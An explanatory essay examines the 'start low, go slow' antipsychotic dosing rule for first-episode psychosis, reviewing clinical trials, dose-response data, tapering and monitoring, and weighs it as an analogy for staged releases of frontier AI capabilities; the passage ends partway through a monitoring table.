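# "Start low, go slow": early psychosis treatment as a model for releasing new AI capabilities in stages

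## What does "start low, go slow" mean, and why apply it to AI?

"Start low, go slow" is a rule for prescribing medicines. The doctor begins with a small dose, raises it in steps, and stops raising it once it works well enough. Doctors in several fields follow this rule, and psychiatrists rely on it heavily for first-episode psychosis, the first time a person has hallucinations, delusions or a similar loss of contact with reality that needs treatment.

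Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face a similar decision. They do not know how a new population will react to a powerful model, and they have to choose how much to release first and how quickly to release more. The clinical rule is worth testing as a template because clinicians have written it down with its reasons and numbers, so each part can be checked separately. The comparison is only about method and does not imply that AI users or the models are ill.

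### The illness and the drugs

Psychosis is a state that several disorders can cause. *The first psychotic episode* (Shivakumar, Cannon and colleagues, 2025), a review for Australian family doctors, lists its core features as hallucinations (perceptions with no external stimulus), delusions (fixed false beliefs) and disorganised thinking or speech. Up to 17% of children and around 8% of adults have isolated or passing symptoms at some point. Doctors diagnose a psychotic disorder only when the symptoms last and impair the person's life. The specific disorder may remain unclear for a while, because a diagnosis of schizophrenia requires at least six months of symptoms and some first episodes turn out to belong to bipolar disorder or another condition.

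Most of the patients are young. *Medical Interventions in Early Psychosis* (Bhaduri, Coulson and colleagues, 2014), a manual for nurses and other staff who do not prescribe, puts the period of highest risk at 15 to 24 years for women and 20 to 24 for men. Few people that age have had to take a medicine every day.

The main drugs are antipsychotics, which reduce psychotic symptoms mostly by acting on the brain's receptors for dopamine, a chemical messenger. The older ones block a dopamine receptor called D2, which reduces hallucinations and delusions in one brain pathway. Bhaduri and colleagues explain that the same blockade in other parts of the brain causes tremor, restlessness and other movement disorders, and raises the hormone prolactin, which can disturb sexual function. Newer, "second-generation" antipsychotics also act on serotonin and other receptors. They cause fewer movement disorders,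 but several cause weight gain, sometimes followed by diabetes, and many cause sedation. The dose matters so much because the same drug causes both the benefit and the harm, partly through the same mechanism.

The drugs work for most people at this stage. Bhaduri and colleagues cite remission rates of up to 90% within 12 months, but also relapse rates of 51% within two years of the first episode and 78% within five. The treatment team therefore has good reason to want patients to still be willing to take the medicine a year later.

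### The Melbourne service and its fourth principle

The best-known written form of the rule comes from the Early Psychosis Prevention and Intervention Centre (EPPIC), which the psychiatrist Patrick McGorry founded in Melbourne in 1992. EPPIC is an early psychosis team, a specialised service that treats people in the first years after psychosis begins. Its manuals are published by Orygen, which McGorry set up in 2001 and which is now Australia's largest mental health research organisation, according to the interview *Clinical Staging, Early Intervention, and Youth Mental Health*. The EPPIC model covers people aged 12 to 25 who are having a first episode or are at risk of one. Medical treatment is one of its 16 core components.

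*Medical Management in Early Psychosis* (Crlenjak, Curtis and colleagues, 2014), the manual for the service's doctors, sets out nine principles for prescribing antipsychotics in a first episode. "Start low, go slow" is the fourth, but the order is not a ranking, and the manual describes the rule as "absolutely essential". The first three principles are choosing a drug by its side effects, handling emergencies, and distinguishing psychosis with mania or depression from psychosis without either. The last five are avoiding combinations of antipsychotics, checking that patients take the drug, watching for side effects, allowing enough time for a response, and treating other conditions such as anxiety.

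In practice the rule is a sequence of decisions with dates attached:

1. Where practicable, the team gives no antipsychotic for 48 hours, to confirm the psychosis and rule out physical causes.
2. It starts one drug at a low dose and raises it slowly to a first target, according to how well the drug works and how well the patient tolerates it.
3. If the response is still insufficient after three weeks, it raises the dose over the next two to three weeks.
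4. If there is no response after six to eight weeks, it switches to another drug.
5. If the second drug fails too, it looks for reasons such as missed doses, substance use or stress in the family, and then considers clozapine, a drug that doctors hold back because it can cause a dangerous blood disorder.

Stepwise adjustment of this kind, guided by response and side effects, is called titration. The patient is frightened or agitated now, but the antipsychotic needs at least two to three weeks to affect the core symptoms, so clinicians often raise the dose for its sedative effect. Crlenjak and colleagues see no reason to do this and tell them to use a benzodiazepine (a fast-acting calming drug) instead. The team can then increase the antipsychotic slowly because the benzodiazepine treats the urgent distress. Anyone who borrows the rule should probably ask what will handle urgent problems in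 the meantime.

"Slow" refers to how fast the dose rises once treatment starts, not to delaying treatment. The same doctors are trying to shorten the duration of untreated psychosis, the time between the first psychotic symptoms and the first adequate treatment, because longer delays go with worse outcomes. The drug-free observation should end once the diagnosis is clear.

### Why start low?

The first reason is that people new to antipsychotics need smaller doses. Crlenjak and colleagues report that patients in a first episode respond faster and more fully than people with established illness, and generally at lower doses. Shivakumar and colleagues put typical effective doses in a first episode at about half of those in chronic illness.

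People taking antipsychotics for the first time can also develop side effects at substantially lower doses than people who have taken the drugs before. They gain weight more easily too, partly because they are younger. According to the manual, raising the dose quickly may worsen side effects, though the evidence on speed looks thinner than the evidence on dose.

First-time patients are more sensitive to both the benefits and the harms of the drug, so a low dose reduces harm while giving up little benefit. Most of the rule's appeal depends on patients having both sensitivities. If they were more sensitive only to the harms, a low dose would still reduce harm, but they would lose more of the benefit.

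The third reason is that a young person's first experience of the drug influences whether they stay in treatment. Couroupis, Francey and colleagues (2016), in *Australian Clinical Guidelines for Early Psychosis*, cite one study in which 45% of first-episode patients were not taking their medication as prescribed during the first six months. Australia's Therapeutic Guidelines, in *Antipsychotic choice for a first episode of psychosis in adults and young people*, give a figure of about half and call poor adherence the largest single cause of relapse. *Adapting the First Episode Psychosis Services Fidelity Scale in Asia* (2026) reports that a study of people who left Singapore's national early psychosis programme identified side effects as a primary reason for stopping treatment. According to the manual, one former EPPIC patient said that, with more information, they would have tried a drug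 with fewer side effects instead of taking the first one offered. This evidence makes it plausible that a gentle start keeps people in care, but does not prove it, because people stop taking medicines for many reasons and a low starting dose affects only some of them.

Experts widely agree on the rule. The 2022 *Systematic literature review of schizophrenia clinical practice guidelines on acute and maintenance management with antipsychotics* compared guidelines from many countries and found little agreement on which drug to use first but strong consensus on lower doses, for the first two of these reasons. EPI-NC (2024), an early psychosis programme in North Carolina, gives its prescribers the same two reasons. But some of the agreement comes from a single source, since the two 2014 manuals and the 2016 guidelines were produced by the same institute and share whole paragraphs. The 2016 guidelines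 also label "start low, go slow" a "good practice point" (GPP), a term guideline writers use for advice that rests more on clinical experience and consensus than on trials. Nearly all the neighbouring advice on acute treatment has the same label, so the rule is no less well supported than the advice around it, but a doctor who follows it is relying mostly on other doctors' judgment. The trials that bear directly on the rule need separate discussion.

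### The rule in milligrams

Olanzapine, a second-generation antipsychotic, illustrates the rule. Crlenjak and colleagues give a starting dose of 2.5 to 5 mg a day, which is a quarter to half of the first target of 10 mg, and a maximum of 20 mg. Clinicians should raise the dose in careful steps over many weeks, and only if the patient needs it, so the target is best read as a point to stop and judge whether to go higher.

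Dosing schedules vary by drug. Risperidone follows a similar pattern, starting at 0.5 to 1 mg, with a target of 2 to 3 mg and a ceiling of 6 mg. Quetiapine starts at 25 to 50 mg and aims for 300 to 400 mg, but the manual recommends raising the starting dose *rapidly*. "Go slow" is therefore a default that a drug's properties can override. The Therapeutic Guidelines page *Monitoring and titrating antipsychotic therapy for a first episode of psychosis* also bases the pace on the severity of symptoms, the person's distress, the treatment setting and how the body handles the drug, and adds that younger people and those new to antipsychotics may need slower increases.

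The 2016 guidelines repeat the olanzapine figures unchanged, but the advice on when to use the drug has become stricter. The 2014 manual already reserved it for patients in whom a first drug had failed. Couroupis and colleagues add a boxed caution, citing studies in more than 90 healthy volunteers in which olanzapine disturbed metabolism within hours or days, and they strongly recommend trying at least one other second-generation drug first. The Therapeutic Guidelines now rank it third-line. Shivakumar and colleagues note with some regret that hospitals still commonly prescribe it for sedation, a use of antipsychotics that the manual tells doctors to avoid.

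Suetani, Dark and colleagues (2026) have since published wider guidance in the *Australian and New Zealand Journal of Psychiatry* guidelines. It covers schizophrenia, which is only one of the diagnoses a first episode can lead to. Suetani told AusDoc, in *Australia's schizophrenia guidelines have long been out of date*, that the past decade had brought no blockbuster treatments but much more attention to patients' physical health. The caution about olanzapine fits that trend.

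The method has two limits for anyone hoping to copy it. A low dose does not make up for choosing the wrong drug, so the team decides whether to use olanzapine before deciding how much. Clinicians are also less sure of the target dose than of where to start and stop. *Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (2026) points out that guidelines give a starting dose, a usual range and a maximum, but not the best dose to aim for.

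### Fitting treatment to the phase

Early psychosis teams adjust more than the dose. In phase-specific treatment, they fit the kind and intensity of care to the phase of illness. Crlenjak and colleagues divide the course into an at-risk period, the acute episode, early recovery, and then either continuing recovery or incomplete recovery with persistent symptoms. They also use a "clinical staging" scheme borrowed from cancer medicine, running from stage 0 (raised risk, no symptoms) to stage 4 (severe, unremitting illness). Under this scheme, earlier illness should get gentler treatment. Clinicians offer education at stage 0, add talking therapy as symptoms emerge, introduce antipsychotics at stage 2 with the first full episode, and reserve clozapine, the drug with the gravest risks, for the later stages.

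The boundary before stage 2 is the most instructive. People at "ultra high risk" have mild or brief psychotic symptoms, or other warning signs, but have not had a full episode, and not all of them go on to have one. In this group, antipsychotics show no significant advantage over more benign treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, so Bhaduri and colleagues advise against them as first-line treatment. They make exceptions for rapid deterioration, a severe risk of suicide when treatment for depression has failed, and growing aggression that endangers others. Even then, the drug is a third-line option, given at a low dose for a limited period. Couroupis and colleagues set the usual threshold for antipsychotics at one week of sustained, frank psychotic symptoms, with exceptions for milder symptoms that bring danger or that persist despite therapy and come with distress or disability.

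Clinicians also reduce treatment slowly in the later phases. The team has less contact with patients as they recover, and patients who stop medication do so gradually, over at least three to six months, with close follow-up.

### From the clinic to AI

Staged deployment means releasing an AI capability to successively larger or less restricted groups, and deciding after each stage whether to open the next. Each stage increases exposure, which covers who has the capability, what is unlocked, what it may do unsupervised, and how often people use it. A gate is the condition for opening the next stage.

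The clinical sources don't discuss AI, so everything from here on is inference. The second of the three reasons for the rule carries over most easily. A society new to a capability has not yet fixed the software, changed the procedures or learned the habits that would protect it, so a small amount of exposure might do harm that the same amount would not do two years later. The third reason has a plausible counterpart in public trust, although people can find it harder to give up a widely used technology than to stop going to a clinic. The first reason is harder to apply, because nothing suggests that a society new to a capability gets most of the benefit from a fraction of the exposure. Some benefits may arrive early if the first users are the ones with the most to gain, but people outside the first stage go without. Starting low with AI therefore looks much more like giving up benefits to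 reduce harm, a trade that first-episode patients are mostly spared.

| In the clinic | Proposed AI counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | A new capability of a frontier model | Fair. A drug's molecule stays the same, though, while developers update models and users attach new tools. |
| Dose | Exposure | Fair. A dose is one number in milligrams; exposure has several parts and no common unit. |
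| Patient | Users and the society around them | **Doubtful.** One patient gets both the benefit and the side effects; AI can harm people who never used it. |
| Prescriber | The developer deciding on release | **Doubtful.** A developer usually earns more when exposure rises. |
| Side effect | Harm from misuse, accidents or the model's own actions | **Doubtful.** Doctors have a list of side effects to look for and ways to measure many of them. |
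| Family | Colleagues, employers and institutions close to the users | **Doubtful.** A family knows what the person was like before. |
| Phase | How well prepared the recipients are | **Doubtful.** Phases describe the course of an illness, and AI users have none. |

The analogy works fairly well for drug and dose, which is enough to make sense of starting with little exposure and adding more in steps. It doesn't tell us when to take the next step. A doctor decides that by observing the patient, but with AI it is hard to identify an equivalent patient to check for side effects.

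## Does starting low help patients?

Trials moderately support the rule. Patients in a first episode often improve on small doses, and larger doses cause more movement problems. Researchers have barely tested the other half of the rule, that raising the dose slowly works better than raising it quickly.

Doctors decide separately what dose to give in the first days and weeks, what dose to continue once the patient has recovered, and whether and how to stop the drug. Evidence about one of these decisions is easy to mistake for evidence about another. Most of the evidence against low doses concerns patients who have already recovered.

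### The Melbourne risperidone study

EPPIC, the Melbourne service whose manual made the rule well known, also ran the study that follows the rule most closely. *Very Low-Dose Risperidone in First-Episode Psychosis* (McGorry, Cocks and colleagues, 2011) reports on 96 patients aged 15 to 30 who joined between January 1996 and June 1997. Every patient began on 1 mg of risperidone a day, went up to 2 mg between days four and seven, and stayed there for four weeks. When the paper came out, the recommended dose was still 4 to 6 mg.

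At the end of this first phase 63 patients were still in the study. The researchers classed 37 of them as fast responders, meaning that no psychotic symptom was worse than mild, the illness as a whole was no worse than mild, and the patient had improved at least a little. Fast responders stayed on 2 mg. The researchers divided the other 26 at random among three options for another four weeks:

| Option for slow responders | Patients | Responders at week 8 |
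|---|---|---|
| Stay on 2 mg | 8 | 4 |
| Go up to 3 mg, then to 4 mg if needed | 9 | 5 |
| Stay on 2 mg and add lithium, a mood stabiliser | 9 | 2 |

Half of the slow responders who stayed on 2 mg had responded by week 8, and the response rate was only slightly higher among those whose dose was raised. Five of the nine patients on 3 or 4 mg met a stricter definition of response, which also required the total symptom score to fall by at least 20%, compared with none of the eight who stayed on 2 mg and one of the nine on lithium. McGorry and colleagues accept that the groups were too small to rank the options.

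The side effects were mild. No patient had acute dystonia, a sudden and often painful muscle spasm that can put a young person off the drug for good. About a third had some rigidity, 14% had akathisia (a distressing restlessness) and about a sixth had a tremor, but nobody had a severe reaction or left the study because of side effects. McGorry and colleagues note that in earlier studies of older antipsychotics at their recommended doses, 62% or more of first-episode patients had movement side effects.

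The study has serious weaknesses. It was open label, so patients and doctors knew the dose, and its first phase had no comparison group. It can show that many patients improve on 2 mg, but they might have done as well or better on 4 mg.

The reported response rate of 59% covers only the 63 patients who stayed through the first phase. Another 33 left during it, 12 because they were not responding and 21 for other reasons, such as a changed diagnosis or missed medication. Counting the 12 as failures lowers the rate to 49%, and counting all 33 lowers it to 39%. The side-effect percentages use all 96 starters, some of whom left too early to develop many side effects. That is a normal way to report safety, but together the two choices make the low dose look better than it otherwise would.

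The mild side effects may not be due to the low dose. The nine patients who went up to 3 or 4 mg had no more movement problems than the rest. Nine patients are too few to prove much, but the result fits the idea that risperidone causes fairly few movement problems at doses up to about 4 mg.

### Small doses against larger ones

Two randomised trials compared doses directly. Merlo, Hofer and colleagues (2002), in *Risperidone, 2 mg/day vs. 4 mg/day, in First-Episode, Acutely Psychotic Patients*, assigned 49 patients at two Swiss hospitals to 2 mg or 4 mg a day for eight weeks, double-blind. Both groups started at 0.5 mg and reached their assigned dose within the first week, so the trial compares target doses and can't show whether starting low helps.

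Symptoms fell by at least half in 15 of the 23 patients on 2 mg (65%) and 21 of the 26 on 4 mg (81%). The difference was not statistically significant, and Merlo and colleagues concluded that the two doses did not differ in clinical improvement. That conclusion favours the lower dose more than the data justify. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of 2 mg to 40 points in favour of 4 mg, so the trial is compatible with a large advantage for the higher dose. However, more patients dropped out on 4 mg (seven) than on 2 mg (three).

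The two groups scored similarly on the usual rating scales for movement side effects. They differed only on computerised tests, in which patients held a stylus steady inside a small hole, traced a track and tapped a plate as fast as they could. Patients on 2 mg were less impaired on these tests at eight weeks, so using 2 mg instead of 4 mg brings a real but subtle improvement in movement.

In the first week of the trial, about 70% of each group also took promazine, a sedating antipsychotic, which means many patients got more antipsychotic than their assigned dose suggests. Two patients on 2 mg and three on 4 mg needed treatment for acute dystonia, and McGorry and colleagues suspect that the added sedatives may have been responsible. If they are right, a low dose of the main drug protects patients only when the team also handles agitation some other way, as the Melbourne manual advises.

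The other trial, also double-blind, used haloperidol, an older antipsychotic, and a wider gap between doses. *Treatment of first episode schizophrenia with low-dose haloperidol* (Oosthuizen, 2003), a doctoral thesis from South Africa, compared 2 mg with the then "standard" 8 mg in 40 patients. The groups did not differ significantly in response, but patients on 8 mg had clearly more movement side effects, took more medicine to counter them and had higher prolactin.

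Oosthuizen also followed 57 patients who started on 1 mg of haloperidol, stayed at that dose for four weeks, then increased it gradually if needed. Most did well, and the average dose after a year was only 1.7 mg. But within 12 months, 12.3% of the 57, about seven people, developed tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements that may be permanent. The rate was much higher than Oosthuizen expected. The patients had started about as low and increased their dose about as slowly as anyone recommends. A low dose makes the quick, reversible side effects less likely, but it may be less effective at preventing harm that builds up unnoticed over months.

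These two are the only drugs with fixed-dose randomised trials in first-episode patients, according to the Japanese Society of Neuropsychopharmacology's *Guideline for Pharmacological Therapy of Schizophrenia* (2021). The guideline grades the evidence for low doses of both as weak, but still advises doctors to start low and consider raising the dose if the effect is insufficient. For olanzapine, quetiapine and aripiprazole, the evidence is more indirect and comes from trials in which doctors could adjust the dose. In the longer first-episode trials of this kind, average doses of olanzapine were between 8.7 and 12.6 mg a day, compared with 20.1 mg in a large trial of people with chronic schizophrenia.

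In the largest flexible-dose trial, *Risperidone and haloperidol in first-episode psychosis*, Schooler, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2005) treated 555 patients with average doses of about 3 mg of either drug. They concluded that relatively low doses brought significant improvement to most patients. However, the trial can't show how low doses compare with high ones, because nobody was assigned to a high dose and doctors tend to give lower doses to patients who need less.

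### The dose–response curve

The best evidence on dose comes from patients who were mostly not in their first episode. *What is Minimally Adequate Treatment of Psychosis* (Osugo and Howes, 2026) reviews a meta-analysis of 68 placebo-controlled trials with 22,495 patients in an acute episode of schizophrenia. The meta-analysis pooled results for 20 antipsychotics by converting each dose to its risperidone equivalent.

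The effect is given as a standardised mean difference, which is the average improvement on the drug minus the average improvement on placebo, divided by the typical spread of scores between patients. The effect was 0.1 at 1 mg a day and 0.4 at 4 mg. A dose of 2 mg produced half of the maximum effect and is also the minimum effective dose, the lowest that reliably works better than placebo. The effect levelled off between about 3 and 5 mg, and higher doses brought no significant further gain.

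A simple formula reproduces these figures:

E(d) = 0.5 × d² / (d² + 4)

Here, d is the daily dose in milligrams and E is the effect. The formula is only an illustration. Osugo and Howes did not fit it to the data, and other curves could pass through the same points.

The dose-response curve uses a standard formula in pharmacology, E(d) = M × d^h / (d^h + D^h), where M is the maximum effect, D is the dose that gives half of it, and h sets how steep the curve is. The half-maximum dose is 2 mg, so D = 2, and the effect at 4 mg divided by the effect at 1 mg is 2^h. The reported effects are 0.4 and 0.1, a ratio of 4, so h = 2. The effect at 1 mg is then a fifth of the maximum, so M = 0.5. If h were 1, quadrupling the dose from 1 to 4 mg would only double the effect.

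| Daily dose (mg) | Effect E(d) | Share of the maximum | Gain from the last mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 20% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 69% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 80% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 86% | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 90% | 0.02 |

On this curve, the usual starting dose of 0.5 to 1 mg has an effect of only 0.03 to 0.10, and its main use is to check that the patient tolerates the drug. The manual's first target of 2 to 3 mg gives 50 to 70% of the maximum effect. Beyond 4 mg, each extra milligram adds very little.

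Brain scans help explain why the side effects follow a different pattern. McGorry and colleagues cite studies in which risperidone occupied about 50% of the brain's D2 dopamine receptors at 1 mg, 66% at 2 mg and 82% at 6 mg. Movement side effects become more likely above about 80%. So from roughly 2 mg to somewhere below 6 mg, the drug works and most patients can still move normally. Doctors who follow the rule enter that range from the bottom.

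The curve also suggests that the Swiss trial was too small to detect a difference between 2 and 4 mg. In the illustration, that difference is 0.15. A trial would need about 700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and Merlo and colleagues had 23 and 26. Trials that directly compared the minimum effective dose with twice that dose found an even smaller difference, 0.08. A trial as small as the Swiss one would very probably find "no difference" even if first-episode patients followed the same curve as everyone else.

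This weakens the claim that first-episode patients lose little benefit on a low dose. The claim may well be true, and the good response rates on 2 mg fit it, but the randomised trials are far too small to show it. If it is false, patients who stay at 2 mg lose perhaps a third of the benefit they would have had at 4 mg. Raising the dose when the response is insufficient is therefore as important as starting low.

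### When the dose is too low

A low starting dose does little harm if it lasts a week, but if the doctor never raises it, the patient may be taking a drug every day without much protection. Osugo and Howes propose that adequate treatment of an acute episode requires at least the equivalent of 2 mg of risperidone a day for at least four weeks, with the patient taking at least 75% of it. Only about 15% of patients show even a minimal meaningful improvement after one week on an antipsychotic, compared with about 55% after six weeks. A doctor who sees no change after a few days on 1 mg has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the drug works. Underdosing is also common, and Osugo and Howes cite estimates that between 35% and 48% of people with schizophrenia get a prescription below the effective range.

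The danger is clearest in maintenance treatment, which people continue after recovery to prevent a relapse. In double-blind trials of people with stable, chronic schizophrenia, those on low doses (50% to 99% of the standard dose) had a 38% higher risk of relapse than those on standard doses. The risk was 72% higher for those on less than half the standard dose. The trials' standard dose was 4 mg for risperidone and 10 mg for olanzapine, so the 2 to 3 mg of risperidone that a first-episode team aims for counts as low. Keeping a recovered patient on that dose may therefore carry some extra risk. But the trial patients had been ill for years, and nobody knows how well the figures apply to a first episode.

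Finland's national registers offer a much larger, though less controlled, test. Taipale, Tanskanen and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Doses of Specific Antipsychotics for Relapse Prevention in a Nationwide Cohort*, followed 61,889 people with schizophrenia and compared each person's periods on a given dose with their own periods on no antipsychotic. This removes the effect of fixed differences between people, such as genetics. The numbers below are hazard ratios for going back to hospital. A ratio of 0.54 means the rate was 46% lower than without an antipsychotic, and a ratio above 1 means it was higher.

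| Share of the standard dose | Risperidone tablets (standard 5 mg) | Olanzapine tablets (standard 10 mg) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60% | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 60% to under 90% | **0.54** | 0.52 |
| 90% to under 110% | 0.68 | **0.40** |
| 110% to under 140% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 140% to under 160% | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| 160% or more | 1.34 | 0.58 |

For 13 of the 15 treatments studied, the risk was lowest at middle doses and rose at lower and higher ones. Risperidone worked best slightly below the World Health Organization's standard dose of 5 mg, which Taipale and colleagues think is somewhat too high. Olanzapine worked best at its standard dose of 10 mg.

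A related Finnish study looked at 5,367 people, all after their first hospital stay for schizophrenia. *Optimal antipsychotic dosing in first-episode schizophrenia*, an expert commentary on the study published by The Mental Elf, reports that the hazard of relapse was 54% higher on doses under 60% of the standard than on standard doses. High doses also had poor results. The commentary concludes that doctors should resist low-dose treatment in the early years of schizophrenia that has required hospital care.

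This result and "start low, go slow" mostly concern different doses, so they conflict less than they seem to. The Melbourne manual's first target for olanzapine is the Finnish optimum, and its target for quetiapine is at or a little below the standard. Only its risperidone target is clearly low by Finnish standards, and the first-episode study pooled all the drugs. When Taipale and colleagues compared low doses of risperidone with the standard dose, they found no difference in risk. Low doses of olanzapine, quetiapine and clozapine did worse than standard doses.

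The register studies can mislead because doctors raise the dose when a patient is getting worse, which makes high doses look harmful. The researchers also estimated doses from pharmacy purchases, so a person who skipped tablets and bought fewer may be counted as taking a low dose. Some of the relapses that the studies link to low doses may therefore come from missed tablets. It would still be a mistake to ignore the pattern, since the maintenance trials also link low doses to relapse.

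### Does a slow start cost valuable time?

The evidence on delayed treatment is extensive but observational. Osugo and Howes cite a review of meta-analyses covering 129 studies and more than 25,000 people. People whose psychosis went untreated for longer had more severe symptoms at long-term follow-up, a lower chance of remission, poorer functioning and a worse quality of life. In response, national guidelines in England recommend that adults start treatment within two weeks of referral, and the World Health Organization recommends aiming for an average delay of less than three months.

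Researchers still dispute whether the delay causes the worse outcomes. People whose illness comes on gradually, with withdrawal from friends and work, may reach a clinic late and also have a poor outlook even with early treatment. Researchers can adjust for such differences but cannot be sure they have removed their effects, and nobody would randomly assign patients to wait months without care.

The closest thing to an experiment is the only two modern trials that compared an antipsychotic with placebo in a first episode, cited in *Helping people to discontinue antipsychotics* (Moncrieff and Horowitz, 2025). Both groups had psychosocial support, and after 24 months they did not differ in symptoms or functioning. One trial was only a feasibility study, and both excluded people at high risk of suicide or violence, so they do not show that most patients can safely do without the drug. But they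 make it harder to believe that every week without medication causes lasting damage.

The dispute matters little for the rule itself, because the rule's steps are short compared with the delay before treatment. In the Melbourne study the median delay was between 95 and 151 days, depending on how patients later responded. The slow start added less than a week before they reached 2 mg. Even if each day of delay did equal harm, the titration would account for a small fraction of the harm, and a service could gain far more by finding patients a month sooner than by dropping the slow start. If each step took months, the cause of the link would matter a great deal.

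### Coming off the drug

Many patients want to stop the medicine once they feel well, and a separate group of trials has tested what happens when they do. The largest in first-episode patients is the Dutch HAMLETT trial, which Sommer, de Beer and colleagues (2025) report in *Early Dose Reduction or Discontinuation vs Maintenance Antipsychotics After First Psychotic Episode*. It enrolled 347 people who had been in remission for three to six months. The researchers assigned 168 to taper the drug until they stopped it or their symptoms came back, and 179 to stay on at least 75% of their dose. The tapering phase lasted six months and the follow-up four years.

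The people who tapered did worse in the first year. Their quality of life was lower at six months, and their odds of relapse were 2.84 times as high at 12 months, though that estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 7.66). But researchers later rated their functioning higher, by 3.6 points at 36 months and 6.1 points at 48 months, on a scale that runs to 100.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was patients' own ratings of their functioning, and the groups did not differ on it at any point. Sommer and colleagues suggest that some patients rated themselves unrealistically. That may be true, but the evidence for a later benefit then depends on secondary measures, in a trial that tested seven measures at up to six time points. The 48-month result (p = 0.003) is fairly unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it justifies another trial more than a change in practice.

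Five people in the tapering group died, three of them by suicide, compared with one death in the maintenance group, which was also a suicide. These numbers are too small to show that tapering caused any of the deaths, but the deaths should still be considered when deciding whether to taper. The trial excluded people who had behaved dangerously or needed coercive treatment during their episode.

The drug itself probably doesn't explain the later benefit, because the two groups were taking similar doses from 12 months onwards. Many in the tapering group had gone back on medication, and 40% of the maintenance group had tapered against the plan. Sommer and colleagues think patients learned from a supervised attempt to stop, because those whose symptoms returned could see what the medicine did for them. The trial did not test this explanation.

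Earlier trials had conflicting long-term results. In a Dutch trial of 128 patients, those who reduced or stopped their antipsychotics relapsed more in the first 18 months, but about seven years after the trial began, 40.4% of them had recovered, compared with 17.6% of those who had continued. In a double-blind trial of 178 patients, one group took 400 mg of quetiapine and the other switched to placebo. Ten years later, 39% of the placebo group had a poor outcome, compared with 21% of the quetiapine group. Neither team had registered its long-term outcomes in advance.

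Béchard, Desmeules and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of antipsychotic discontinuation or maintenance on the process of recovery*, pooled eight such trials with 560 patients. Patients who stopped antipsychotics were about twice as likely to reach functional recovery, but that figure comes from two trials with 128 patients, and Béchard and colleagues rate its certainty as very low. Hospital admissions were about twice as common after stopping, though the difference was not statistically significant.

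Researchers have studied speed more in trials of reducing or stopping treatment than in trials of starting it. Moncrieff and Horowitz argue that withdrawal itself can cause a relapse, because the brain adapts to the drug by becoming more sensitive to dopamine. They recommend reducing the dose very gradually, in steps that get smaller as the dose falls, because the same cut removes more of the effect at a low dose. In the table above, going from 4 mg to 3 mg loses 0.05 of the effect, while going from 2 mg to 1 mg loses 0.15. For long-term users, they suggest cutting the most recent dose by 5% to 10% each month, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested this exact schedule.

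The evidence for slow tapering is mixed. In a Taiwanese trial, stable patients who cut their dose by a quarter every six months, without aiming to stop, relapsed no more often than those who stayed on their dose. But Osugo and Howes report that, after a first episode, stopping abruptly and tapering off over several months raised the risk of relapse by similar amounts. HAMLETT also used progressively smaller cuts and still had more relapses in the first year. These patients had already recovered on the drug, and their brains had had months to adapt to it, so their results are a poor guide to how quickly a new patient should start.

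### A range that other patients mapped

A doctor who starts a new patient on 1 mg of risperidone already knows a good deal about higher doses from data on thousands of other patients, most of whom had been ill for longer. The drug starts to work reliably at about 2 mg, adds little benefit beyond 5 mg, and causes more movement problems as the dose approaches 6 mg. The doctor raises the dose slowly to find out where in that range this particular patient will do best.

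Much of that knowledge came from doses that now look too high. The recommended dose of risperidone was 4 to 6 mg before first-episode services settled on 2 to 3 mg, and the "standard" haloperidol dose in the South African trial was four times the dose that seemed to work as well. Researchers found the low doses by working down from the high ones, and the earlier patients bore the side effects.

The dose range is also better studied for some harms than for others. Most of the dose trials lasted weeks, long enough to detect stiffness or restlessness but usually too short to detect tardive dyskinesia. Seven of Oosthuizen's patients developed tardive dyskinesia on doses that would have seemed safe in the short trials.

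A developer releasing a new AI capability does not know the smallest exposure that would do any good, or the exposure at which harm would start to rise. "Low" then means only "less than we might have released", and the first stage could be too small to reveal anything or large enough to do damage. Experience with earlier models can help estimate part of this range if the new capability behaves much as theirs did.

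## What does close monitoring add?

Some side effects of antipsychotics cause no symptoms at first, and a low dose does not reliably prevent them. Early psychosis teams therefore weigh patients, test their blood and check their movements on a fixed schedule, which catches some harms early enough to treat. But many clinics don't do these checks, and the checks help patients only if someone acts on the results.

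### The schedule

NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, tells doctors to treat each new antipsychotic as an "explicit individual therapeutic trial". Before the first dose they record what benefit they expect, how long it should take, and which side effects this person would most willingly tolerate. The measurements then follow a timetable:

| When | What the team checks |
|---|---|
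| Before the first dose | Weight, waist, pulse, blood pressure, blood glucose, blood fats, prolactin, movement disorders, diet and exercise. Some patients also get a heart tracing. |
| Throughout, and especially while the dose is rising | Symptoms, side effects, movement, and whether the person takes the drug |
| Weeks 1 to 6 | Weight, every week |
| Week 12 | Weight, pulse, blood pressure, glucose, blood fats |
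| One year, then yearly | The same as week 12, plus waist |

The later results are hard to interpret without the first row. If nobody tested a patient's glucose before treatment, a high reading at week 12 could come from the drug or could predate it. The weekly weighing suits the timing of the weight gain, which Bhaduri and colleagues report is fastest in the first 12 weeks.

NICE makes the specialist team responsible for these checks for at least the first year, or until the patient is stable if that takes longer. The family doctor may take over only after that. According to Bhaduri and colleagues, nurses and case managers can weigh patients and measure waists, but doctors have to make sure this happens and interpret the results. Case managers are often the first to hear about a side effect. They should call in a doctor, without waiting for the next review, if a patient has changed the dose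 on their own, is clearly getting worse or is planning a pregnancy.

Teams also check whether treatment is working. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Clozapine and CBT for First-Episode Psychosis* (Edwards, Cocks and colleagues, 2011) describes how EPPIC, the Melbourne service, checks every patient for lasting psychotic symptoms 9 and 12 weeks after treatment starts. A dedicated team then reviews anyone who still has hallucinations or delusions at week 12. The review is useful because some of these patients turn out to have been on too low a dose.

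Most of the responses below come from Bhaduri and colleagues. The weight threshold comes from Germany's national guideline, *The new S3 guideline on schizophrenia (living) 2025*, and the last row comes from Edwards and colleagues.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Fasting glucose above 7 mmol/L | Treat as a sign of diabetes and refer to a family doctor or diabetes clinic |
| Blood fats that stay high | Diet and exercise first, then consider a statin |
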